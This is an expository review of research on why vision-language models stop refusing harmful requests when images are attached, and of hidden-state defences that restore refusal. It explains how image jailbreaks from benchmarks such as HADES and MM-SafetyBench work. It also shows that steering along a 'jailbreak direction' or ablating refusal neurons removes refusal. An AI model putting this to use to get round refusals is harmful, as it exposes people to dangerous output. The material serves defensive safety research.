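*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections with random changes of the same size. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, each at an early, a middle and a late layer, giving 15 combinations of model and layer, which they call cells. They used only requests from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench that the model had refused as text.

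For each request they measured the shift caused by a harmless image and the shift caused by a jailbreak image. They averaged the shifts from harmless images and scaled the average to length one, written $\hat d$. They then subtracted it from the state with the jailbreak image, at one layer:

$$\tilde h = h - \lVert \Delta h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert\, \hat d$$

The length $\lVert \Delta h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$ is the size of the shift when the same request is paired with a harmless image. In the example above, suppose the blank picture's shift of (−3, 4) is typical. Its length is 5, $\hat d$ is (−0.6, 0.8), and the correction gives (1, 7) − 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (4, 3), the same result as CMRM. The control subtracted a vector of the same length in a random direction.

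With the jailbreak image, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 test requests. Removing the mean shift at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while using the random direction instead left it at 15.9%. Removing the mean shift increased refusals significantly more than the random direction did in 13 of the 15 cells, or in 11 after a stricter correction for making 15 comparisons. The two cells that failed the basic test were at early layers.

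The random control is fairly weak. It rules out general disruption as the cause, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with any given direction, so subtracting it barely affects whatever controls refusal. Showing that the effect is specific to the image-induced shift would also require subtracting other meaningful shifts of the same size, such as the difference between two harmless topics.

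Yin and colleagues found that removing the shift raised refusal by 6 to 29 percentage points at early layers and by 54 to 79 at late ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a correction at layer 24 of 32 still raised refusal by 69 points, which fits the idea that the refusal signal is too weak better than the idea that it arrives too late. However, late changes also affect the first word of the response more directly, and that is the word they scored.

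### What the shift consists of

Within each model, the shifts pointed in similar directions. In every cell, every request's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean cosine was 0.68.

Harmless and jailbreak images moved the state in almost the same direction. The cosine between their average shifts was 0.949 in that cell and at least 0.75 in all the others. Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly reflects the presence of an image, and that jailbreak images differ by pushing the state further along it.

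Their probes only partly support the claim about size. A probe using just the position along the shared direction distinguished jailbreak images from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for one using the size of the rest of the hidden state. Probes given the whole hidden state reached about 0.99, and did just as well after the researchers removed the shared direction. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of image must therefore lie in other directions.

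In the audit, Yin and colleagues also compared the mean image-induced shift with a direction computed from text alone, by contrasting requests that the model refused with ones it answered. The cosine between the two was positive in all 15 cells and averaged 0.35 (range 0.17 to 0.65). The paper does not state clearly which way the text direction points, but subtracting it raised refusal in 13 cells, so it presumably points from refusal towards compliance. If so, images also move the state towards compliance.

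The overlap is real but modest, since a cosine of 0.35 means that about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The paper's significance test gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000, but it treats the 15 cells as independent even though layers of the same model are not independent. Counting each model once raises the probability to 0.5⁵, or about 3 in 100.

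LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have hidden states of the same length, so the researchers could test each model's direction in the other. Neither direction restored refusal in the other model, and the two were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.04. On 20 requests, at layer 10 of Pixtral, the model's own direction raised refusal from 30% to 90%, while LLaVA's lowered it to 15%. These results are weak evidence on whether images do the same thing in both models. Separately trained networks would not be expected to use the same coordinates, so the same effect could appear as different vectors.

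### How much refusal comes back

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the answers are scored. When Yin and colleagues looked for refusal phrases at the first step of the answer, removing the mean shift raised refusal by an average of 41 percentage points across the 15 cells. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers instead, the average rise was 8 points, though removing the mean shift still beat the random direction in 13 cells.

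The rise was smaller because the judge counted 81% to 95% of the answers as refusals before any correction, compared with 11% to 32% for the phrase list. If the judge was right, the image mostly stopped models from opening with a stock refusal, but many of them still declined or deflected the request. The judge may also have counted too many answers as refusals. Liu, Shang and colleagues used the same model to judge answers to other requests, and it classified 61.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers as unsafe.

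Even the phrase-list figure varies between runs. Removing the shift raised refusal to 61.9% in the first run, but to only 34.9% in a second run on the same model and layer, and 32.5% in a third with 40 requests. The paper attributes the second run's lower figure to the inclusion of requests that had been used to estimate the direction, but including them would normally make the correction look more effective.

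The choice of requests also affects the results. The researchers kept only requests that the model had refused as text, so the text-only refusal rate was 100% by design and an image could only lower it. The comparison with the random direction is still fair because both tests used the same requests. But some benchmark texts refer to a picture, and a model given only the text may decline them because the picture is missing. Removing the image's effect could bring back that kind of refusal.

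Two results suggest that this is not the main explanation. Refusal also rose from 44.0% to 70.0% on JailBreakV, whose texts don't need a picture. The models could also still use pictures with the correction applied. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.9% normally and 68.4% with the correction at layer 16, compared with 33.2% without the pictures.

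### No correction works best everywhere

Yin and colleagues compared removing the mean shift with three alternatives. Two of them subtract a different direction scaled to the same length, either the text direction just described or the average shift for jailbreak images minus the average for harmless ones. The third is an emphatic written instruction to ignore the image. The table gives the refusal rate at the latest layer tested in each model, from the lower-scoring second run.

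| Model | Jailbreak image | Mean shift removed | Text direction removed | Jailbreak-minus-harmless shift removed | Told to ignore the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 52.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 27.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5% | 36.9% | 47.7% | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 64.6% | 44.6% | 50.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 52.1% | 89.6% | 47.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 53.2% | 76.6% |

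Each rate is based on 47 to 65 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences show that models need different corrections. The jailbreak-minus-harmless direction did best in three models. The two shifts it comes from are nearly parallel, so this result suggests that the small difference between them matters for refusal. However, the direction also had an advantage, because the researchers estimated it from the same kinds of attack they tested it on.

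Telling LLaVA-1.5-7B to ignore the image moved its hidden state further from the text-only state and barely increased refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, an emphatic instruction to ignore the image worked about as well as removing the shift the image caused in the hidden state, so a model can recover refusal without direct changes to its hidden states.

The audit's directions differ from the published methods they are named after, so the table is not a ranking of those methods. The "CMRM-like" direction is the text direction, but CMRM uses the difference between text and a meaningless picture, which is much closer to the audit's mean shift. The "ShiftDC-like" direction leaves out the captions and the safety direction that ShiftDC depends on.

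All the models in these studies are open, and most date from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain whether the same corrections would help current models. Yin and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the correction and chose images to get around it.

The account also does not easily explain why some models refuse more often when an image is present, as Qwen3-VL-2B does with a blank picture. An image can shift the hidden state towards refusal as well as away from it. The idea that images move the state away from familiar text therefore predicts that refusal will change, but the direction has to be measured separately in each model. In the one model where Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested the cause of the blank picture's effect, changing the state at the last input token alone produced only about half of the effect.

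## The view that refusal depends on text and has no equivalent for images

If an image moves a model's hidden states away from where it learnt to refuse, moving them back should restore refusal, but only if the model represents the harm in a form that can trigger refusal. A more pessimistic view is that refusal depends on harmful text, and that models have no equivalent mechanism for harmful images. A model might then answer a harmful image request because nothing in the request triggered refusal.

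Jiaxuan Li, Jiahao Zhang and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, published in August 2026. They studied ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six are adapted, and the other four were released as natively multimodal.

### Varying the text and the image separately

VISAFE-EVAL tests whether refusal follows the text or the image, using 472 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench. It has eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the words of the request shown in type, in handwriting or on a poster. Each condition is combined with three kinds of text: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral question about how to do the activity in the picture. This gives 24 versions of every request and about 11,300 inputs per model.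 GPT-4o judges whether each answer is a refusal.

| Share refused | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Unrelated harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful words in type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
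| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 92.6% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 65.3% | 87.5% |

When the harmful request was in the text, most models refused at a similarly high rate with or without a harmful picture. But the picture lowered refusal by 11 to 14 points in GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised it by 10 points in Qwen3-VL-2B. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that even a blank picture can change refusal, so refusal can't depend on the text alone.

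Models rarely refused an unrelated harmless question because of a harmful picture. They refused 18.0% of these inputs on average, compared with 13.9% when the picture was a harmless photograph, so the harmful content added only about four percentage points. This is hardly a safety failure, because a model can safely answer a harmless question whatever the picture shows.

The neutral question is a better test, because the picture determines what the model would be helping with. With this question, the models refused 65.3% of the harmful pictures on average, ranging from 10.4% to 93.4%. Harmful pictures can therefore lead to refusal without harmful text, although the judge also counted evasive answers as refusals.

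Showing the harmful words instead of a scene raised the average to 87.5%. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read in the image. As with MM-SafetyBench, the difference could also arise because words are clearer than scenes.

The high refusal rate for harmful text is also partly a result of how the researchers selected requests. They kept only the 472 of 992 candidates that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. The gap between text and pictures might be smaller for requests that models refuse less reliably.

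Other research also suggests that wording matters. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, kept the HADES pictures and replaced the harmful text with a neutral request. Refusals fell from 96.5% to 65.3% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2-8B, another open model. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which describes a method for configuring what a model refuses, also reports that vision contributes only weakly to refusal. The method adds a training objective to strengthen that contribution.

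### How the search for safety neurons worked

To explain this behaviour, the researchers looked for the neurons that cause refusal. A neuron here is a single number computed inside a layer, such as one entry in the intermediate vector of the feed-forward network. Each model has about a million candidates, too many to test one by one.

They began with a probe. They gave each model 900 harmful and 900 harmless text requests, and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. Labelling requests by what the model did reduces the risk of selecting neurons that merely respond to words for weapons or drugs. For each neuron $n$, they measured how far its average value differed between the two groups, relative to the spread within them:

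$$d_n = \frac{\bar a_n^{\text{refused}} - \bar a_n^{\text{answered}}}{s_n}$$

They gave this score the sign of the neuron's weight in the probe and kept neurons whose signed scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and they took the 500 strongest to the next step.

The second step tested causation with activation patching. While the model processed a harmful request, the researchers replaced one neuron's value with its average over harmless requests. They then measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would begin with a typical refusal word. They used the average instead of zero because a neuron may never be zero in normal use, and an unusual value could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to refusal.

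Patching almost any neuron changes the output slightly, so the researchers also patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate group. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall in refusal probability over 250 harmful requests, they compared it with the mean and standard deviation for the controls:

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

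Suppose patching a candidate neuron lowers the refusal probability by 0.012 on average, while patching the controls lowers it by 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Then $Z$ = (0.012 − 0.001) / 0.002 = 5.5, a result very unlikely to occur by chance. The researchers corrected for the large number of tests and accepted only neurons that lowered refusal when patched.

The last problem is self-repair. When researchers disable one neuron, others can take over its role, so a single search misses the backups. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the search twice, each time holding every confirmed neuron at its average activation on harmless inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the first round found only 50 of the final 130.

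### Many neurons for text and few for images

The search found 48 to 130 text neurons per model, with an average of 88, or about 0.01% of all neurons. Most were in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* also points to these networks, using a different method. Bypassing them in layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision raised the attack success rate much more than making attention uniform did.

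Ablating the text neurons, by holding them all at their average values on harmless requests, lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same collections. Refusal fell by 2 to 21 points on a different collection, Do-Not-Answer. The models otherwise worked almost normally, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

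For images, the researchers built a second dataset, VISAFE-DETECT, with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures. Every picture comes with the same neutral question, so the text can't reveal which ones are harmful. They then ran the same search, with one extra type of neuron included, and found zero to nine visual neurons per model.

The next table shows how ablating each set changed refusal on VISAFE-EVAL, in percentage points. The figures for harmful text are averages over the eight image conditions.

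| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful text, text neurons ablated | Harmful text, visual neurons ablated | Neutral question and harmful picture, text neurons ablated | Neutral question and harmful picture, visual neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
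| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | – | +0.2 | – |
| Average of all models with such neurons | 88 | 5 | −42.9 | +0.6 | −19.7 | +5.2 |

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful text by 43 points on average, while ablating the visual neurons hardly changed it. With harmful pictures, ablating the visual neurons raised refusal in most models.

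Pictures can also lead to refusal partly through the "text neurons", which are named for how the researchers found them. Ablating these neurons lowered refusal of harmful pictures with neutral text by about 20 points on average. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusal fell four times as much for these inputs as for harmful text. Much of the refusal of pictures remained after the ablation, and the researchers did not find what causes it.

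In some models, the ablation seems to remove the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. On Do-Not-Answer, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", by 30.5 points, but its refusal rate as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 7.5 points. The researchers divide the change in judged refusals by the change in stock phrases, so a ratio near one means that the decision itself changed. On the VISAFE-EVAL text requests, the ratio was 0.09 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.88 for GLM-4.1V. The method may contribute to this problem, because the patching step selects neurons by their effect on the first word of a refusal. The 43-point average uses GPT-4o's judgements, so it doesn't merely reflect lost phrases.

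### Why the search may have missed a visual mechanism

On new pictures from VISAFE-DETECT, ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40.0 points, with the largest drop coming from a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The effect almost disappeared on VISAFE-EVAL's harmful pictures, where the text varied. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond to visual patterns common in the VISAFE-DETECT pictures rather than to harm in general.

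However, the detection set is not very varied. One collection, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of its harmful pictures, while the text search drew equally on three collections. With more varied pictures, the image search might have found neurons that generalise better.

The search also covered only the language model and read each neuron only at the last input token, so it would miss a mechanism in the image encoder, in the projector, or at the image tokens' positions. It also could not find much in GLM-4.1V, which refused only 5.7% of the harmful detection pictures. Gemma-4-31B is the best evidence for the researchers' view, because it refused more than 90% of those pictures by the phrase count, yet the search found no visual neurons in it. But its refusals may depend on many neurons that each have too small an effect to pass the test.

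### Five directions or fifty

A mechanism spread over many neurons could still be simple if their combined activity lies along a few directions. The researchers therefore looked for the directions that best separate the hidden states for harmful inputs from those for harmless ones, and removed between one and 100 of these directions at one layer.

With text, removing more than about five directions added little. With pictures, the effect kept growing up to 50. The researchers conclude that safety for text takes up about five directions and safety for images at least 50. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as changes in the rate of stock refusal phrases in percentage points:

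| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The comparison with random directions weakens this conclusion. For pictures, the first direction alone lowered refusal by 25 points more than a random one, and 50 directions lowered it by 28 points more than 50 random ones. Most of the additional drop from using 50 directions instead of one therefore also occurs with random directions. In this model, a single direction accounts for most of the drop in refusal for pictures beyond what random directions cause.

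The text result is also weak, because removing five directions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by only four points more than removing random ones. Removing more directions soon stops reducing refusal further, and most of it remains. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal in text models by removing one direction, but they removed it at every layer. The text result was much stronger in GLM-4.1V, where removing five directions lowered refusal by 48 points. The researchers report the random control only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it is unclear whether the 50-direction result would hold up better in other models.

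Corrections based on text alone may still be insufficient. The defence in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* removes one set of harmful directions computed from image tokens and another computed from text tokens. When it removed both sets from Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 8.7%. The rate rose to 17.5% when it removed only the image set and 26.7% when it removed only the text set. On JailBreakV, where the text carries the attack, leaving out the text set weakened the defence more than leaving out the image set. Images therefore seem to add something harmful that a correction for text doesn't fully remove, although this does not show that models have a separate refusal mechanism for images.

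### Layers that respond after a learned input is added

*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* presents evidence from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision that refusal of harmful text doesn't automatically carry over to images. The paper reports the cosine similarity between hidden states at the last input token, both for pairs of harmless requests and for pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. If a layer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, similarity should be lower for the mixed pairs. With text, this gap appeared at about layer 9 and was widest near layer 20. There was no clear gap in those layers when the harmful requests combined a harmful image with harmless text.

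The researchers then trained a small extra input, called a security tensor, without changing the model's weights. One version is a pattern added to the image, and the other is a set of extra vectors placed between the image and the text. The training data had 400 harmful images with refusals as the correct answers, 400 harmless images with similarly worded text and normal answers, and 200 other harmless examples.

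With the image version, the model refused 84.2% of harmful test requests, up from 24.8%. With the text version, it refused 81.9%. Both versions also worked on types of harm missing from the training data. On a separate set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 0.25% to 7.75% with the image version but only to 0.5% with the text version.

The extra input changed the hidden states of harmful image requests more than those of harmless ones, and this difference grew across layers 9 to 20. The researchers conclude that the extra input activates the layers that already distinguish harmful text. This fits the results for other models, since the method worked less well in Qwen-VL-Chat and worst in LLaVA-1.5, and both use language models with weaker safety training.

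The shared layers don't prove a shared mechanism, because many other computations take place in the middle of a model. The extra input may have given the model a new way to refuse pictures that happens to use the same layers. Researchers could test this by removing the text refusal direction and checking whether the extra input still works. The layer comparison also covers only one model.

### Making a text refusal direction work for images

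D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini ran a stricter test, using a refusal direction computed only from text requests that a model had refused or accepted. They strengthened this direction while models captioned harmful and harmless pictures from the ViSU dataset. In most layers, this raised refusal more for the harmful pictures than for the harmless ones, so the text direction does respond to harm in pictures.

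The refusal direction also responds to pictures in general. In Gemma3-4B, the hidden states for both harmful and harmless pictures pointed strongly towards refusal. Strengthening the direction at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless pictures. Yin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in other models, a push towards compliance.

To separate harm from the mere presence of a picture, D'Incà and colleagues took the average hidden state for randomly coloured images, $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, and subtracted it before measuring the component along the refusal direction $\hat d$:

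$$c = (h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot \hat d$$

Their method, MARS, pushes the state towards refusal only if $c$ is positive. Suppose that the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the states of the coloured images average (6, 2). A harmless photograph with state (5, 3) and a harmful one with state (8, 3) have components of 5 and 8 along the refusal direction, both positive. Subtracting the coloured images' average component, 6, gives $c = -1$ for the harmless photograph and $c = 2$ for the harmful one, so MARS pushes only the harmful photograph's state towards refusal.

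To limit damage to other abilities, the push is only as long as the distance from the subtracted state to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for accepted text. MARS also chooses the layer from text data. These are the shares of ViSU pictures that models refused to caption:

| Model | Harmful, unchanged model | Harmful, MARS | Harmless, unchanged model | Harmless, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
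| Gemma3-4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The subtraction is essential in some models. Without it, Molmo2-8B refused 99.2% of the harmless pictures. On videos, MARS also raised refusals of harmful requests, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5-8B.

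These results are hard to reconcile with the strong view that refusal has nothing to do with images. Although the direction came from text, it distinguished harmful pictures from harmless ones well enough to raise refusal mostly for the harmful ones. The results still fit a weaker view, that the models have information about harm in pictures but it seldom triggers refusal on its own.

The method lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%, although the other four models kept their scores. Safety may also have improved less than refusal rates suggest, because D'Incà and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases. By this count, InternVL3.5-8B with MARS refused 88.3% of requests on HADES with neutral text, but a separate safety classifier rated only 79.8% of its answers as safe. If the classifier was right, at least 8.5% of the answers contained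 a refusal phrase and were still unsafe.

### One direction for harm in text and images

The most direct evidence against separate mechanisms comes from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models whether a request was safe given a picture, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. In 57 pairs of inputs, the safe and unsafe versions differed by only one word of the request. In another 60 pairs, they differed only in one small region of the picture, such as a traffic light shown in a different colour.

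In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the average difference between safe and unsafe states pointed in almost the same direction for text pairs and picture pairs, with a cosine of 0.92. Adding the direction found with pictures changed the verdicts on the text pairs, and adding the direction found with text changed the verdicts on the picture pairs. Removing the direction from five layers left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions left at least 92%.

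The same experiments suggest why a model might fail to use this direction for pictures. In some cases, a model could identify the hazard when asked about it but still judged the input safe. In these cases, the hidden states of the text after the picture moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as they did in pairs the model judged correctly. Increasing this text's attention to the relevant image tokens corrected the verdict in 32 of 59 such cases.

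A shared direction for safety verdicts is not necessarily a shared direction for refusal, because these models judged safety only when instructed to. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also pushed the models towards "unsafe" while they answered freely. The share of answers that warned of a risk rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, compared with 46–48% for random directions.

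## Whether the model still recognises harm when an image is present

A model that answers a harmful request with an image attached may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. A late, weak or shifted refusal signal could occur in either case. Zou and colleagues argue that the image keeps the model from recognising the harm, because probes trained on text classified most of their unsafe image inputs as safe. Wei and colleagues argue for what they call the recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis, in which the model still represents the request as harmful but the image moves the model into a state where it doesn't refuse.

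The remedy depends on which view is correct. If images hide harm from models, developers need to improve how models interpret requests that include images. If models already recognise the harm, better interpretation will not help much, and developers need to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing.

### Harmless, refused and jailbroken requests

For their main analysis, Wei and colleagues limited the harmful inputs to those whose text was explicitly harmful, whatever the image showed. They took 7,290 of these from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and 3,000 harmless inputs from LLaVA's training data. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, they compared the hidden states at the last input token for three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered.

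The researchers first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction separated the harmless requests from all the harmful ones, whether or not the model had refused them. If the image had made the answered harmful requests look harmless, they should have been close to the harmless group along this direction. The second direction separated refused requests from answered ones. Linear probes also distinguished the three groups (harmless, harmful but refused, and harmful but answered) almost perfectly in the middle and late layers.

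Many of the harmful answers also contained a safety warning, such as a remark that the activity was illegal. This suggests that the model had recognised the harm at some point, even though it went on to help.

### The jailbreak direction and the jailbreak-related shift

To measure how an image moves a request from refusal to compliance, Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction at each layer. It points from the average state of refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, to the average state of answered ones, $\mu_{\text{jail}}$, and has length one:

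$$d^{(\ell)} = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the image-induced shift that lies along this direction:

$$s^{(\ell)} = \Delta h^{(\ell)} \cdot d^{(\ell)}, \qquad \tilde s^{(\ell)} = \frac{s^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \Delta h^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

The second quantity, $\tilde s$, is the cosine between the image-induced shift and the jailbreak direction. For example, if an image shifts the state by (−4, 3) and the jailbreak direction is (−1, 0), then $s$ = 4 and $\tilde s$ = 4/5 = 0.8.

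Measured values are much lower. In the middle and late layers, $\tilde s$ tended to exceed 0.3 for harmful requests the model answered and to stay below 0.1 for harmless ones. A cosine of 0.3 means that only about 9% of the shift's squared length lies along the jailbreak direction, so most of the change an image causes is in other directions.

Wei and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to the generated images from HADES and found that both the jailbreak-related shift and the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose as the harmful content became clearer. They also used CLIP to rank five generated images for each request by how well they matched the text. Better matches produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. The wording of the requests can't explain this, because every rank contained the same requests.

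These results count against the view that the image hides the harm. A clearer picture of something dangerous should make the danger easier to recognise, yet the model became more likely to help. This may be because a relevant picture makes the request look more like the ordinary picture questions that LLaVA learnt to answer.

### Removing and adding the jailbreak direction

The researchers then changed the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving the text, image and weights as they were. They removed a share $\alpha$ of the jailbreak-related shift wherever $\tilde s$ was above 0.2:

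$$\hat h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} - \alpha\, s^{(\ell)} d^{(\ell)}$$

The table gives the attack success rate with images that combine a generated scene and harmful words.

| Share removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| 100% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The opposite test started with harmful requests that the model had refused and moved their states along the jailbreak direction. A push half as large as the average shift in successful jailbreaks made the model answer 67.7% of these requests harmfully, and larger pushes raised this to about 80%. Pushes in random directions produced harmful answers to at most 1.6%. The jailbreak direction therefore has a strong causal effect on whether this model refuses.

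Removing the whole shift is also their proposed defence, JRS-Rem. They compared it with four others on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Defence | Attack success, HADES | Attack success, RedTeam2K | Accuracy on ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 49.8% | 64.0% |
| Written safety instruction (AdaShield) | 29.0% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Caption in place of the picture (ECSO) | 31.6% | 28.6% | 57.8% |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 42.5% | 64.1% |
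| CMRM | 74.5% | 51.0% | 45.2% |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 21.9% | 64.0% |

JRS-Rem had an advantage on HADES because its direction was estimated from other HADES requests. On RedTeam2K, a separate set of harmful requests, it made the model hardly safer than a written instruction did, but it preserved accuracy on school science questions much better. The direction does not seem specific to HADES. Directions estimated from the other two datasets lowered attack success on HADES to 13.2% and 13.6%, and a direction estimated from one category of harm also worked on other categories.

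CMRM, which subtracts the effect of a meaningless picture, did far worse here than in the tests by Liu, Shang and colleagues. This may be because the pictures in HADES match the requests, so a meaningless picture captures less of their effect.

### Why the interventions fit both explanations

JRS-Rem could work equally well if the image did stop the model from recognising the harm. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model recognises the request as harmful, and the second measures how strongly the state points towards refusal. The model refuses when the second number is above 3.

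| Explanation | Text alone | With image | Image-induced shift | After JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image hides the harm | (6, 5) | (2, 1) | (−4, −4) | (6, 5) |
| The model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | (6, 5) | (6, 1) | (0, −4) | (6, 5) |

If refused requests typically resemble the text-only state and answered ones resemble the state with the image, the jailbreak direction is (−0.71, −0.71) in the first case and (0, −1) in the second. In both cases, removing the shift along this direction restores refusal, and adding it to a refused request produces compliance. The direction contains whatever distinguishes answered requests from refused ones, which could include a lower estimate of harm.

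As with CMRM and ShiftDC, part of the success follows from the subtraction itself. Removing the whole shift returns the state to its text-only position along the jailbreak direction, so a model that refuses the text alone should usually refuse again.

Only the first number distinguishes between the two explanations. The evidence on it comes from the principal component analysis, the probes and the safety warnings, and each has a weakness.

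Wei and colleagues took their harmless and harmful requests from different datasets. The harmless ones were everyday questions about photographs, while many of the harmful ones were instructions with generated pictures or pictures of words. The direction that separated the two sets may therefore partly reflect style. Zou and colleagues also used LLaVA's training data for their safe examples, but they made typographic versions of those too, so the type of picture didn't reveal which requests were harmful. Their probes did much worse on image inputs, though this could also be because the text of their harmful requests was neutral.

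The count of safety warnings is probably too high. Wei and colleagues searched for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also for "please note that" and "it is essential to", which appear in many ordinary answers. In the paper's example, "it is essential to" first introduces harmful advice and later appears in a real warning.

Even a real warning may not show whether the model recognised harm when it began to answer. If the warning follows harmful text, that text is already part of the model's input and could have prompted the warning. *HARC* (2026), a study of text models, computes separate harmfulness directions for the request and for the answer, which would help to tell whether a model recognised harm before it answered or while it was answering.

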